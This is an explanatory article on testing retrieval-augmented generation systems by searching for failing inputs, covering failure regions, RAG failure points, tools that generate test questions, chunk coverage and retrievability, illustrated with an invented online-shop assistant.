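# Testing retrieval-augmented systems by searching for inputs that make them fail

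## What is a retrieval-augmented system, and what is a failure region?

A retrieval-augmented system is a computer program that answers questions using a collection of documents. Its retriever picks out the few passages that best match the question, and its generator, a large language model, writes an answer from the question and those passages. The technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Organisations use it when answers depend on material that was not in the model's training data or that changes too often for retraining, such as internal manuals, patient records, course notes, or a shop's terms and conditions.

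Users can phrase the same question in countless ways, and the documents change, so a fixed list of test questions covers very little of what the system may receive. Testers have therefore borrowed search methods from software engineering. A search runs some inputs, scores how close each one came to a failure, and uses the scores to choose or rewrite the next inputs. This works better when failing inputs lie close together in groups, called failure regions, because even a near miss then suggests where to look, whereas an isolated failure gives no hint of where to find another.

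### One question, from the documents to the answer

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers from the shop's policy pages, and a customer asks: "Can I return opened headphones?"

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, describe indexing as the first phase, which takes place before any customer arrives. A program cuts the documents into short passages, called chunks; the shop's pages yield 100. An embedding model, which is a neural network, then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and a database stores the vectors. Texts with similar meanings should receive similar vectors. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, warn that some questions become unanswerable if the chunks are too small, and that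 noise gets into the answers if they are too long.

Four of the shop's chunks bear on the customer's question:

- Chunk 12: customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery for a full refund.
- Chunk 13: for hygiene reasons the shop does not take back opened headphones, cosmetics or swimwear, unless they are defective.
- Chunk 31: refunds reach the customer's account within five working days.
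- Chunk 57: the customer pays the return postage.

When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the database compares that vector with all 100 chunk vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The retriever returns the *k* chunks with the highest similarity. For a question *q*, Kim and colleagues write this set as *R*ₖ(*q*). The shop's assistant uses *k* = 3. Suppose the four highest scores are 0.81 for chunk 13, 0.78 for chunk 12, 0.66 for chunk 57 and 0.64 for chunk 31. Then *R*₃(*q*) contains chunks 13, 12 and 57, but not chunk 31. A template joins these three chunks to the question and to an instruction such as "Answer using only the context", and the generator writes, "No, unless they are defective."

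Working systems often have more stages. Barnett and colleagues describe a rewriter that uses a language model to restate the question in light of the earlier conversation, a re-ranker that reorders the retrieved chunks, and a consolidator that trims them to fit the prompt's limits. A fourth component, the reader, then filters out noise and puts the answer into the required format.

Kim and colleagues argue that if the retriever misses the relevant text, the language model cannot compensate, however capable it is. This is true of the shop's hygiene rule, which no model could know from elsewhere. It is less true of general knowledge because, as they also note, a language model can often answer those questions correctly without the documents.

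### What a tester can vary

A tester of the shop's assistant can change four things. The first is the question, which the tester can rephrase, lengthen, misspell or load with a false assumption. The second is the document that holds the answer. Changing it may change which answer is correct. For example, if the shop removes headphones from chunk 13, "no" becomes wrong. The third is the rest of the collection. A new page of advice on headphones leaves the rule in chunk 13 unchanged but may push that chunk out of the top three. The fourth is the settings, including the chunk size, the number *k*, the embedding model and the wording of the prompt. A tester who changes several of these at once will find it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

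Four terms describe the search. A seed is an input that the search starts from or keeps for further rewriting; here, "Can I return opened headphones?" A mutation is a change that produces a new candidate, such as "I've opened my headphones. Can I still get a refund?" A fitness score is a number that measures how close an input came to causing a failure. For the shop, this could be the rank of chunk 13. If a mutation moves that chunk from first place to third, the answer may still be right, but another mutation could drop the chunk from the prompt. The oracle decides whether a test passed or failed. It may be a rule (the answer must refuse the return and mention the exception for defects), a person, or a second language model acting as judge.

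The fitness score and the oracle can use the same measure. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes a search that scores the quality of each response and the distance of each input from failures already found. Quality can be measured by text overlap, numerical distance or a language model's judgement. Both case studies use a language model, and one adds a numerical comparison because the application it tests produces structured data. A response whose quality score falls below a cut-off counts as a failure, so an error by the judge misdirects the search and distorts the final count of failures.

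### The seven failure points

Before testers began to automate such searches, Barnett and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia published a list of seven points where these systems fail, drawn from three systems. The first ranked research papers for doctoral students and answered questions about the papers. The second answered students' questions about a course, in a pilot with 200 students that began in October 2023. The third was built on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions and answers prepared by experts, and used GPT-4 to generate answers to 1,000 of those questions. (They give the number of documents as 4,017 in one place and 15,000 in another.) The table pairs each point with an invented example from the shop.

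| Failure point | What goes wrong | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing content | No document holds the answer, and the system answers anyway | No page covers repairs; the assistant promises a repair service |
| 2. Missed the top-ranked documents | The right chunk ranks too low | Chunk 13 comes fourth |
| 3. Not in context | The retriever finds the chunk, but a later stage drops it | The consolidator trims chunk 13 to save space |
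| 4. Not extracted | The chunk is in the prompt, but the generator misses the answer | The assistant repeats the 30-day rule from chunk 12 |
| 5. Wrong format | The generator ignores an instruction about format | The customer asks for a table and gets a paragraph |
| 6. Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too specific | "Some goods are not returnable" |
| 7. Incomplete | The answer omits something that was in the prompt | "No", without the exception for defects |

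The list reflects the systems of its time. The third point arises from limits on prompt length, and one lesson from the course assistant was that an 8K context gave more accurate responses than a 4K one. The paper also does not count how often each point occurred, so testers cannot use it to decide where to spend effort. The list is most useful today for the order of its stages. A customer who is told "Yes, within 30 days" cannot know whether the system went wrong at point 2, 3 or 4, but a tester who has logged the retrieved chunks and the final prompt can find out.

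Barnett and colleagues concluded that a retrieval-augmented system can be validated only while it is in operation, because questions with known answers rarely exist for a new document collection. The search methods of the following years are largely attempts to overcome this limitation by generating questions from the documents themselves.

### Failure, fault and failure region

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) summarises how the engineering body IEEE relates mistakes, faults and failures. A developer makes a mistake, the mistake may put a fault into the software, and the fault may produce a failure when the program encounters it. For a retrieval-augmented system, a failure is an observed answer or retrieval that violates a stated requirement, and a fault is the underlying cause of one or more failures.

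In an ordinary program, a fault is a wrong piece of code that an engineer can point to. In a retrieval-augmented system, the cause of a failure may be a chunk boundary that separates a rule from its exception, two pages that contradict each other, or an embedding model that places "headset" too far from "headphones". Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, observe that faults in natural-language prompts lack a precise definition, and the same is true of most of these causes. In practice, engineers can instead identify a fault by its repair. If one change makes a group of failures disappear and breaks nothing else, those failures probably had a common cause.

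The definition of a failure region needs four ingredients. Let *x* be a complete input, that is, a question together with the documents and settings in force. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the system fails on *x*. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a measure of the distance between two inputs, and choose a threshold *τ* and a step length *r*. A failure region is then a set of inputs that meets two conditions:

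- *p*(*x*) ≥ *τ* for every *x* in the set;
- a chain of inputs within the set connects any two members, and no step in the chain is longer than *r*.

The second condition requires the members of a failure region to be neighbours. Sentences can't touch as points on a plane can, so the tester has to state how far apart two sentences may be and still count as neighbours.

We describe failure with a probability, rather than a simple pass or fail, because the same question with the same three chunks can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and in the usual setting the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. With fixed settings and a fixed collection, the retriever normally returns the same chunks every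 time, so the probability of a retrieval failure is 0 or 1, unless a language model rewrites the question first.

Testers estimate *p*(*x*) by repetition. Yoon and colleagues run each input several times and count it as passing if at least half of the outputs are correct. With few runs, the result depends heavily on chance. If the assistant fails a question 30% of the time, five runs will all give correct answers with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Three or more answers will be wrong about 16% of the time, which would wrongly place the question in a failure region at a threshold of 0.5. The choice of 0.5 is also debatable. A shop whose assistant makes legally binding promises might want to find every question that fails one time in twenty. Five runs are far too few for that, because all five answers to such a question would be correct about 77% of the time.

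Geometry gives a reason to expect failure regions in the retrieval stage. If every vector has length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product *v*·*c* of the question vector *v* and the chunk vector *c*. Chunk *j* outranks chunk 13 exactly when *v*·(*c*ⱼ − *c*₁₃) > 0, which is true on one side of a flat boundary in the space of question vectors. Chunk 13 drops out of the top three wherever at least three other chunks outrank it. The questions that miss it therefore fill regions with flat boundaries, and a question well inside one can change somewhat in meaning and still miss chunk 13. Generator failures are not guaranteed to form such regions, since a single "not" can reverse the right answer.

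Other papers define failure regions differently. *VPP-ART* (2021) puts all the failure-causing inputs of a program into one region. Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin (1991), in *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions*, give each fault its own region, which may consist of several separate parts. This works well when the faults are known, but a tester of a retrieval-augmented system starts with failures and distances and has to infer the faults. The number of regions may also differ from the number of faults. If chunk 13 generally ranks too low, questions about opened headphones and questions about worn swimwear will both fail, forming two regions that are far apart in subject but have the same cause.

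### Where the idea comes from

Shimeall and colleagues credit Paul Ammann and John Knight with the first description of failure regions. Their 1988 paper, *Data diversity*, proposed that a program that fails should try again with slightly altered data, so that it could survive faults that testing had missed. The second attempt succeeds only if the altered data lie outside the set of inputs that make the program fail.

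A preprint of the article is an appendix to Knight's (1987) NASA report, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*. The programs came from an earlier experiment in which students wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and their inputs included a list of points on a radar track. Ammann and Knight took inputs on which a program failed, varied two coordinates across a fine grid while holding everything else fixed, and marked where the output was wrong. At the grid's resolution, the regions were solid, with no correct results inside the boundary. Their sizes differed greatly. A grid spacing of 0.2 was enough to show the region for one fault, but another required a spacing of 0.000001.

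How well a retry worked depended on the size of the failure region. Ammann and Knight moved each radar point by 0.01 in a random direction and allowed two retries. This eliminated the failures for four of the seven faults. It multiplied the probability of failure by 0.43 for a fifth fault and by 0.96 for a sixth, where it barely helped. They explained the difference using *Q*, the probability that altered data still fail, given that the original data failed. After *n* retries, the expected probability of failure is *p* times the average of *Qⁿ*, where *p* is the program's failure probability on a single run. *Q* can also be applied to the shop. If half the paraphrases of a failing question also fail, *Q* is 0.5, and a customer who gets a wrong answer and rephrases the question twice will get two more wrong answers a quarter of the time. A high *Q* helps testers because one failure leads them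 to many others, whereas with a low *Q* a test can be very close to a failing input and still pass.

In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop studied 30 known faults in two programs written for the same reactor shutdown function and found that the inputs triggering each fault formed contiguous regions. He explains this clustering by noting that a faulty calculation typically goes wrong over a range of values, for instance because a boundary is in the wrong place. Earlier calculations stretch and bend that range when one traces it back to the inputs, and can split it into several separate regions. Later calculations may hide part of the error, much as a generator may give the right answer despite a missing chunk. Bishop also pointed out that his application was fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones found during development,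 which are not typical of the faults that remain in finished software.

*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) presents a testing method based on this clustering. It uses an earlier classification of failing inputs into three patterns. Failing inputs form one or a few compact areas in a block pattern, a narrow band in a strip pattern, and isolated points or tiny areas scattered over the whole input space in a point pattern. The paper's example of a strip pattern is a program that takes two numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 10 and checks *x* + *y* > 3 when it should check *x* + *y* > 4. The program fails only where the sum is greater than 3 and at most 4, a diagonal band that covers 3.5% of the square. If a test at (2.2, 2.2) has passed, a test at (2.1, 2.1) is largely wasted because it is so close.

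All three patterns could plausibly occur in the shop. Questions about opened headphones would form a block. If the assistant turns "free delivery on orders of €50 or more" into "over €50", it fails on every order of exactly €50, regardless of the goods or where the customer lives, and these failures form a strip. A single product code that the embedding model confuses with another would form a point.

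Adaptive random testing generates several random candidates (ten in the experiments of Chen and colleagues) and runs the one farthest from its nearest already-tested neighbour. On 12 small numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, it needed 1% to 52% fewer tests than plain random choice to reach the first failure, and at least 34% fewer on nine of them. The method helps little with a point pattern, because distance from a passed test then carries no information. Huang and colleagues, who reviewed 140 papers on the method, report that blocks and strips were more common than points in earlier studies, and *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) lists several independent reports of contiguous regions. But this evidence comes from conventional programs, mostly with numbers as inputs, and people agree on how to measure the distance between numbers.

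### When are two questions neighbours?

Sentences come with no such agreed distance. Suppose the assistant wrongly promises a refund in reply to both of these questions:

- A: "I've opened my headphones. Can I still get a refund?"
- B: "Is it too late to send back a headset once the seal is broken?"

A simple way to measure the distance between two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two together, then subtract the result from one. A and B have 22 different words between them and share only "a", so their distance is 1 − 1/22, or about 0.95. With a step length of 0.5, they belong to two regions unless the tester finds other failing questions that link them through short enough steps. The tester can instead measure the distance between the questions' embeddings. A good embedding model should place A and B close together because they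 ask the same thing, which would put them in one region. A third option is to compare the chunks that the retriever returns. If it returns chunks 12, 31 and 57 for both questions, their distance is zero.

Each measure can also mislead. "I haven't opened my headphones. Can I still get a refund?" differs from A by one word, a distance of 0.18, but promising a refund is correct in this case, so the test passes. Word distance therefore places A close to a question that passes and far from one that fails for the same reason as A. Embeddings may not handle the negation much better. A count of failure regions is meaningful only if the tester states the distance measure and step length used to get it.

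Yoon and colleagues measured how much the choice of distance matters. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 46 prompt templates, with no retrieval stage, for tasks such as arithmetic, logic and text classification. For each template, they ran a variant of adaptive random testing on a pool of at most 1,000 inputs and scored how early the failures appeared from 0 to 100, where random order scores near 50. One distance used file compression, treating two texts as close if a compressor can shorten them well together. Another compared two-character or two-word fragments, and a third compared sentence embeddings.

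Only the compression distance beat random order by a statistically significant margin across all the tasks, with an average gain of about 7%. Scores varied widely between tasks. On a task about where a walker ends up after a series of instructions, compression scored 82.6 and sentence embeddings scored 48.7, no better than chance. On a task about sorting encyclopaedia entries into categories, embeddings scored 66.6 and compression 51.9. On a task about the order of adjectives, embeddings scored 36.5, well below random order, which means that using them would have delayed finding the failures. Yoon and colleagues suspect that some tasks depend on the form of the text and others on its meaning. They suggest predicting the best distance for a task from its inputs, but leave this to future work.

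## How can tests be derived from the document collection?

A language model can write both test questions and expected answers from a new document collection. Given chunk 31 of the shop's pages, it might write the question "When will my refund arrive?" and the expected answer "within five working days". The tester puts the question to the assistant, and a judge model compares the assistant's answer with the expected one.

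Some tools generate all their questions before the system answers any. Others record which chunks the retriever has returned and generate the next questions from those it has not yet returned.

### Question scenarios

*RAGProbe* (Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), from the Deakin group that listed the failure points, generates questions in a single pass using six "evaluation scenarios". Each scenario specifies how to sample and split the documents, which chunks to use, what prompt to give the question-writing model, how many examples to include and which criteria to use for judging the answer. For a question about a number, the tool picks a chunk that contains one and has GPT-4 write a question and answer from that chunk. For a combined question, it gives GPT-4 three random chunks.

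The test used ten documents from each of three public collections (research papers, Wikipedia articles and web pages) and 30 questions per scenario. Five open-source retrieval-augmented systems answered every question, so each rate below is based on 150 answers. Three of the systems used versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one used a preview of GPT-4, and one used a small open model. The examples are from the shop.

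| Scenario | In the shop's assistant | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "How many days do I have to return something?" | 45% |
| Date or time | "When did the current returns policy start?" | 40% |
| Multiple choice | "Who pays return postage: the shop, the customer or the courier?" | 29% |
| Several questions, one document | "How long do I have, who pays the postage, and when do I get my money?" | 78% |
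| Several questions, several documents | "Can I return headphones, do you ship to Norway, and how do I reset my password?" | 91% |
| Answer not in the collection | "Do you repair headphones?" | 65% |

Combined questions fail more often partly because they have more parts that can go wrong. An answer failed if it missed any criterion, including completeness, so one wrong part out of three was enough. If a single question fails 40% of the time and the three parts fail independently, the combined question fails with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. This matches the observed rate for questions on one document, so combining the questions may not have made each part any harder. For questions that span several documents, the 91% failure rate corresponds to about 55% per part, which suggests an added difficulty. A likely cause is that the retriever turns the whole text into one vector, and a vector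 for headphones, Norway and passwords together may not be close to any of the three relevant chunks.

Quivr failed 17% of the questions that had no answer in the collection, and Danswer failed all 30. Sivasothy and colleagues found on inspection that Danswer was answering from its language model's training knowledge. In one of their examples of this scenario, the system is asked to explain quantum mechanics and passes only if it says it does not know. Whether a good explanation counts as a failure depends on the requirement, and a shop might well prefer that its system refuse such questions.

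RAGProbe also produced more failures than RAGAS, an existing toolkit that generates questions from documents, with rates of 53% to 62% per collection compared with 37% to 42%. Sivasothy and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results, and found no significant difference. There were too few pairs for a significant result, because the two-sided *p*-value cannot be below 0.25 with three collections or below 0.0625 with five systems. These are the two values they report. RAGProbe produced more failures in every pair, but half of its scenarios are combined or unanswerable questions, and a tester can raise any system's failure rate by asking more of those.

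### Hard passages, missing answers and unused passages

RAGProbe mostly picks its chunks at random. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) chooses passages more deliberately. It divides each document into as many sections as it needs questions and uses no section twice. Some questions come from the sections that are hardest to read, as measured by the Flesch Reading Ease score. Others have no answer in the document. To produce these, the tool either has a language model invent a question without seeing the document's sections or writes the question from a different document. The remaining questions come from the unused sections.

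The experiment used 60 PDF files, half written by GPT-5 Nano and half real documents from the internet. RAG-TESTER generated 50 questions per file, or 3,000 in total. Eight language models were each paired with three embedding models, and each of the 24 configurations answered every question, producing 72,000 answers. A baseline that ignored readability and unused sections generated another 3,000 questions, which produced a further 72,000 answers. A judge model marked 21,633 answers to RAG-TESTER's questions as failures (30.0%), compared with 20,293 for the baseline (28.2%). Four larger models rechecked a sample of these verdicts and confirmed about four in five. RAG-TESTER therefore found 6.6% more failures than the baseline, a difference of less than two percentage points in the failure rate.

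This small overall difference conceals larger ones that point in opposite directions:

| Models | Answers per method | Failures, RAG-TESTER | Failures, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Nano | 36,000 | 8,880 (24.7%) | 7,132 (19.8%) |
| Gemma 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek R1 | 27,000 | 8,448 (31.3%) | 7,879 (29.2%) |
| Llama 3.2 | 9,000 | 4,305 (47.8%) | 5,282 (58.7%) |

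On the OpenAI models, RAG-TESTER found 24.5% more failures than the baseline. (Maiztegui and colleagues report 19.68% because they divide by RAG-TESTER's count instead of the baseline's.) On Llama 3.2, it found fewer failures than the baseline. Maiztegui and colleagues attribute this to the model's weakness, saying it fails so often that any question can expose a failure. That explains why the baseline found many failures, but not why RAG-TESTER found fewer. The reason may be unanswerable questions, which a weak model passes if it often replies "I don't know".

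The baseline had no unanswerable questions, so RAG-TESTER's lead may come entirely from adding them. The totals don't separate the effects of hard passages or unused sections. The experiment also made retrieval easier than it is in the shop. Each document had its own index, and the retriever searched only the document the question came from or, for an unanswerable question, the document the tool had paired it with, so a new advice page on headphones could not have pushed chunk 13 out of the top three.

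The choice of documents affected the failure rate more than the choice of questions did. RAG-TESTER's questions produced failures in 37.4% of answers on the real PDFs (13,450 of 36,000) and 22.7% on the generated ones (8,183 of 36,000). Maiztegui and colleagues suspect that the irregular layout, jargon and noisy formatting of real files caused the difference. A team that tests on tidy, generated documents is likely to underestimate its system's failure rate.

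A question written from a single passage can also be ambiguous if other passages answer it differently. In one published example, the question was about the "key financial figures" of conservation programmes in New Mexico, and the expected answer gave the sums in the section from which the tool had written the question. The system answered with different sums from another section of the same document. This was counted as a failure, although the question did not specify which figures to give.

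RAG-TESTER records which sections it has written questions from, which may differ from the sections the retriever returns. For example, if the tool writes "Who pays if I send something back?" from chunk 57 and the retriever returns chunks 12, 13 and 31, chunk 57 counts as used even though the generator has never received it.

### Counting the chunks that the retriever returns

Kim and colleagues count the returned chunks instead. For a set of test questions *T* and a collection *C*, chunk coverage is the number of different chunks that the retriever returns for at least one question, divided by the number of chunks in the collection:

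CC(*T*) = |⋃ *R*ₖ(*q*)| / |*C*|, where the union runs over all questions *q* in *T*.

The question about opened headphones retrieves chunks 12, 13 and 57, so it covers 3% of the shop's 100 chunks. A second question that retrieves the same three adds no coverage. Since every question retrieves three chunks, covering all 100 takes at least 34 questions. Coverage doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so the three chunks still count as covered if the assistant replies "Yes, within 30 days".

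Kim and colleagues use the measure in a loop that generates tests. The tester supplies optional initial questions, a budget of retrievals and a target coverage. Suppose the shop starts with the headphones question, a budget of 150 and a target of 90%.

1. The program runs the question, records chunks 12, 13 and 57, and computes a coverage of 3%.
2. Coverage is below the target, so the program lists the 97 chunks that it has not yet seen and gives each one to a language model, which writes a question that the chunk answers.
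3. The program runs the new questions. "When will my refund arrive?", written from chunk 31, retrieves chunks 31, 12 and 44, of which 31 and 44 are new. "How should I pack a battery?", written from chunk 78 on shipping lithium batteries, retrieves three product descriptions and misses chunk 78.
4. Suppose coverage now stands at 85%. The program writes new questions for the 15 remaining chunks, including chunk 78. It stops when coverage reaches 90% or the budget runs out.

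The algorithm uses the feedback in step 4, where it tries chunk 78 again because the retriever missed it. As published, it also reruns all the earlier questions in every round and counts these reruns toward the budget. A tester can skip them as long as the retriever returns the same chunks every time.

The experiments covered five datasets. MIMIC-IV contains hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal illnesses, and the other four contain financial reports. All the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, the embedding model text-embedding-3-small and *k* = 3. The financial datasets came with questions, while GPT-4o-mini generated those for MIMIC-IV using the loop above. Kim and colleagues then compared ways of ordering each fixed pool of questions, including a random order and a coverage-guided order that favours questions that add the most new chunks.

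| Dataset | Chunks | Questions | Coverage with all questions | Tests to reach half of that, guided | Tests to reach half of that, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 2,160 | 1,709 | 25.4% | 248 | 530 |
| ConvFinQA | 13,444 | 3,454 | 13.3% | 871 | 1,226 |
| FinQA | 16,940 | 6,251 | 16.9% | 1,406 | 2,115 |
| TAT-DQA | 16,552 | 9,059 | 24.0% | 1,948 | 2,925 |
| VQAonBD | 5,722 | 9,813 | 38.3% | 1,080 | 2,096 |

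On average, the guided order reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times faster than the random one (range 1.4 to 2.1). It was 4.2 times faster than an order that deliberately favoured repetition, but no tester would use such an order. Half of the attainable coverage is also a modest goal, since on ConvFinQA the retriever reaches it after returning under 7% of the chunks.

"Faster" here means with fewer tests. To pick the question that adds the most new chunks, a program needs the retrieval results for every remaining question, so it must first run the retriever on the whole pool. Running fewer tests saves computation in the later steps, where one language model writes each answer and another judges it. These steps usually take far more computation than retrieval, but the saving would shrink if retrieval also required a language model to rewrite each question.

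Kim and colleagues also drew random sets of 30, 50 and 100 questions and found that sets with higher coverage had less overlap between the chunks they retrieved. For sets of equal size, this is almost true by definition. Fifty questions retrieve 150 chunks, counting repeats, so the more different chunks there are, the fewer repeats there can be.

### Does higher coverage find faults earlier?

A tester cares about coverage only if it helps to find failures. Kim and colleagues scored each answer and its retrieved chunks on several measures, such as whether the chunks support the answer, and counted a score of zero as a failure. They then grouped the failures into faults and calculated how early each order revealed them, using a standard measure called the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If there are *n* tests and *m* faults, and the first test to reveal fault *i* comes at position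 *TF*ᵢ, then

APFD = 1 − (*TF*₁ + … + *TF*ₘ)/(*nm*) + 1/(2*n*).

A value of 0.7 means that, on average, a fault first shows up about 30% of the way through the tests. Every order included the whole pool of tests, so the orders differed only in how early they revealed the same faults.

Kim and colleagues report that guidance by coverage improved APFD by 10% to 25% over random order. This holds for 27 of their 29 comparisons, one for each pairing of a dataset with a measure. The largest gain was on VQAonBD, where APFD rose from 0.669 to 0.839, so the average fault appeared 16% of the way through the tests instead of 33%. The two exceptions both come from MIMIC-IV. For faithfulness, the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved chunks support, APFD was 0.566 with guidance and 0.562 without, a gain of under 1%. For groundedness, a related measure, random order did better, at 0.615 against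 0.597. Kim and colleagues report that the groundedness result disappeared when GPT-5-mini wrote the questions, but their stated minimum gain of 10.4% excludes both exceptions.

The way they count faults is a more serious problem. Two failures count as the same fault if their questions retrieved largely the same chunks, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of shared chunks divided by the number of distinct chunks the two questions retrieved together) with a threshold of 0.8. A coverage-guided order postpones questions that repeat the same chunks, and under this rule their failures add no new faults. Because the order and the fault count both favour new chunks, some of the guided order's lead would appear even if new chunks had no connection with new causes of failure.

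In the shop example, such a count can differ from the number of causes. Suppose chunk 13 ranks too low and two questions about opened headphones fail, one with chunks 12, 31 and 57 in the prompt and the other with chunks 12, 31 and 44. The prompts share two of four chunks, a similarity of 0.5, so the failures count as two faults, although correcting the ranking of chunk 13 would fix both. Conversely, if the generator misreads two different sentences in the same three chunks, the two errors count as one fault.

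Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to check whether the threshold mattered. The guided order came first, random order second and the repetitive order last in 140 of 145 cases, and all five exceptions were the MIMIC-IV groundedness result. But with *k* = 3, changing the threshold within this range could hardly have affected the results. Two sets of three chunks can share three, two, one or none, which gives similarities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore merges only failures with identical chunks. Only a threshold below 0.5 would have changed the grouping much, and even that would not have shown whether shared chunks are a good sign of a shared cause. Settling that would require grouping the failures independently of the retrieved chunks, for example by the repair that fixes each failure.

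Failures were also very common in these systems. In the financial datasets, where labels identify the page with the answer, the systems retrieved no chunk from the right page for 51% to 73% of the questions. At such rates, running the tests in almost any order finds a failure within the first few, so the results give little indication of how coverage would perform on a well-tuned system that fails on one question in a hundred.

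### Why some chunks stay unreached

The retriever never returned 62% to 87% of the chunks, even after every question in the pool had been used. On ConvFinQA, it returned more than 10,000 results for 3,454 questions, but these contained only about 1,800 different chunks.

One reason some chunks go unreached is that, as Kim and colleagues explain, the financial question pools cover every page, but each page yields several chunks and not every chunk has its own question. This cannot fully explain the result for MIMIC-IV, where the loop aimed questions at the unreached chunks and still covered only a quarter of the collection. Coverage stalled after about 500 tests and rose again only after about 1,600. Kim and colleagues attribute the stall to the limits of the question-writing model. Records of patients with the same illness may also be too alike, since "What did the abdominal scan show?" fits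 hundreds of them. If the tests had been ordered by always taking the question that reached the most new chunks, coverage could not have stalled and then risen, because every question that added coverage would have come before the first that added none. The order for MIMIC-IV must have followed some other rule, at least in part.

Search engine researchers studied the same problem long before language models. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, proposed measuring how easily a search system lets users reach each document, in addition to how good its results are. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, give the formula for the retrievability of a document *d*:

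*r*(*d*) = Σ *o*_q · *f*(*k*_dq, *c*), summed over all queries *q*.

Here *o*_q is the likelihood of the query, *k*_dq is the rank of the document for that query, and *f* is usually 1 if the rank is within the top *c* and 0 otherwise. If every query has weight 1, *r*(*d*) is the number of queries that retrieve the document. Chunk coverage is then the share of chunks for which *r* is greater than zero. Retrievability is more informative than coverage because it distinguishes a chunk retrieved by one question from a chunk retrieved by 500. Researchers usually summarise how unequal retrievability is across documents with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all documents are equally retrievable and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all retrievals.

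Ideally, the sum would cover every query that users might ask. Since no such list exists, Azzopardi and Vinay generated queries from the collection itself, using single words that occur at least five times and pairs of adjacent words that occur at least 20 times. To test such substitutes, Sinha and colleagues compared four kinds of artificial query with real ones from AOL search logs, using collections of news articles, web pages and Wikipedia articles. Retrievability scores from artificial queries had minimal or negligible correlation with those from real queries for the usual methods, though one variant did better. On the news articles, the Gini coefficient was 0.60 with real queries and between 0.31 and 0.46 with artificial ones, so real users reached a narrower part of the collection.

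These were short queries to a conventional keyword index, and a language model may write more realistic questions. Even so, the result is a reason not to use chunk coverage to predict which chunks customers' questions will reach, since generated questions may reach different ones.

Other causes lie in the embeddings. In principle, a question can retrieve almost any chunk, because a question with the same vector as chunk 78 has a similarity of 1 with it, and no other chunk can score higher. Exact duplicates are an exception. If the shop's delivery notice appears word for word on four pages, all four chunks have the same vector, and with *k* = 3 the retriever always leaves one out, which does no harm. Any other chunk may be missed because no question a person would write has a vector close enough to the chunk's. A tester can check for this by using the chunk's own text as the question. If the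 retriever returns the chunk, the index works, and the earlier questions failed because of their wording.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *With Argus Eyes* that some texts are persistently hard to retrieve. Their targets were the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and their queries were the opening paragraphs of directly related articles. For example, the query might be the paragraph on Romanesque architecture and the target the paragraph on a church. They ranked each target against 799 paragraphs chosen at random from those with no direct link to the query, and calculated how often it came in the top 50. For Contriever, a widely used embedding model, the average was about 11%, not far above the 6% expected by chance. Rates varied greatly between targets, and a small statistical model could predict them from the target's vector alone, with correlations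 of 0.64 to 0.78 across eight embedding models.

A tester could use such a prediction to write questions for the riskiest chunks first, before running any search. The measured rates do not apply to the shop, because two linked encyclopaedia subjects are much more loosely related than a question and its answer. It is not obviously an error for a search for an architectural style to miss a church.

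Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit of another kind. It concerns sets of chunks, not single ones. Suppose a collection has *n* chunks with vectors of *d* numbers, and that for every possible set of *k* chunks there should be some question that retrieves exactly that set, with the weakest member scoring at least 2*γ* above the best outsider. Two questions that retrieve different sets must then have vectors at least 2*γ* apart. A ball of radius *γ* around each question vector overlaps with no other, and all these balls fit inside one of radius 1 + *γ*. Comparing the volumes gives

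(number of sets of *k* chunks) ≤ (1 + 1/*γ*)^*d*.

The shop's 100 chunks form 161,700 sets of three. With *γ* = 0.1, the value Weller and colleagues use, the right-hand side is 11^*d*, so the vectors need at least six dimensions. For a million chunks and *k* = 10, the minimum they calculate is 52. The embedding models they tested have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so for small *k* the theorem rules out very little in practice.

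Their results with real models are more worrying. They wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?", each with two correct descriptions. Only 46 of the descriptions were relevant to any question, and the questions asked for nearly every possible pair of them. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions in the top 100. When they searched only the 46, they still could not find every pair within the top 20. Twelve dimensions are enough for those 46 if a program adjusts the vectors directly, so the models' poor results on the small version come from how they learn to represent text, not from the limit proved by the theorem. A keyword method called BM25 came close to a perfect score, but its score fell by about 89% when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 descriptions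 at once, answered every question correctly.

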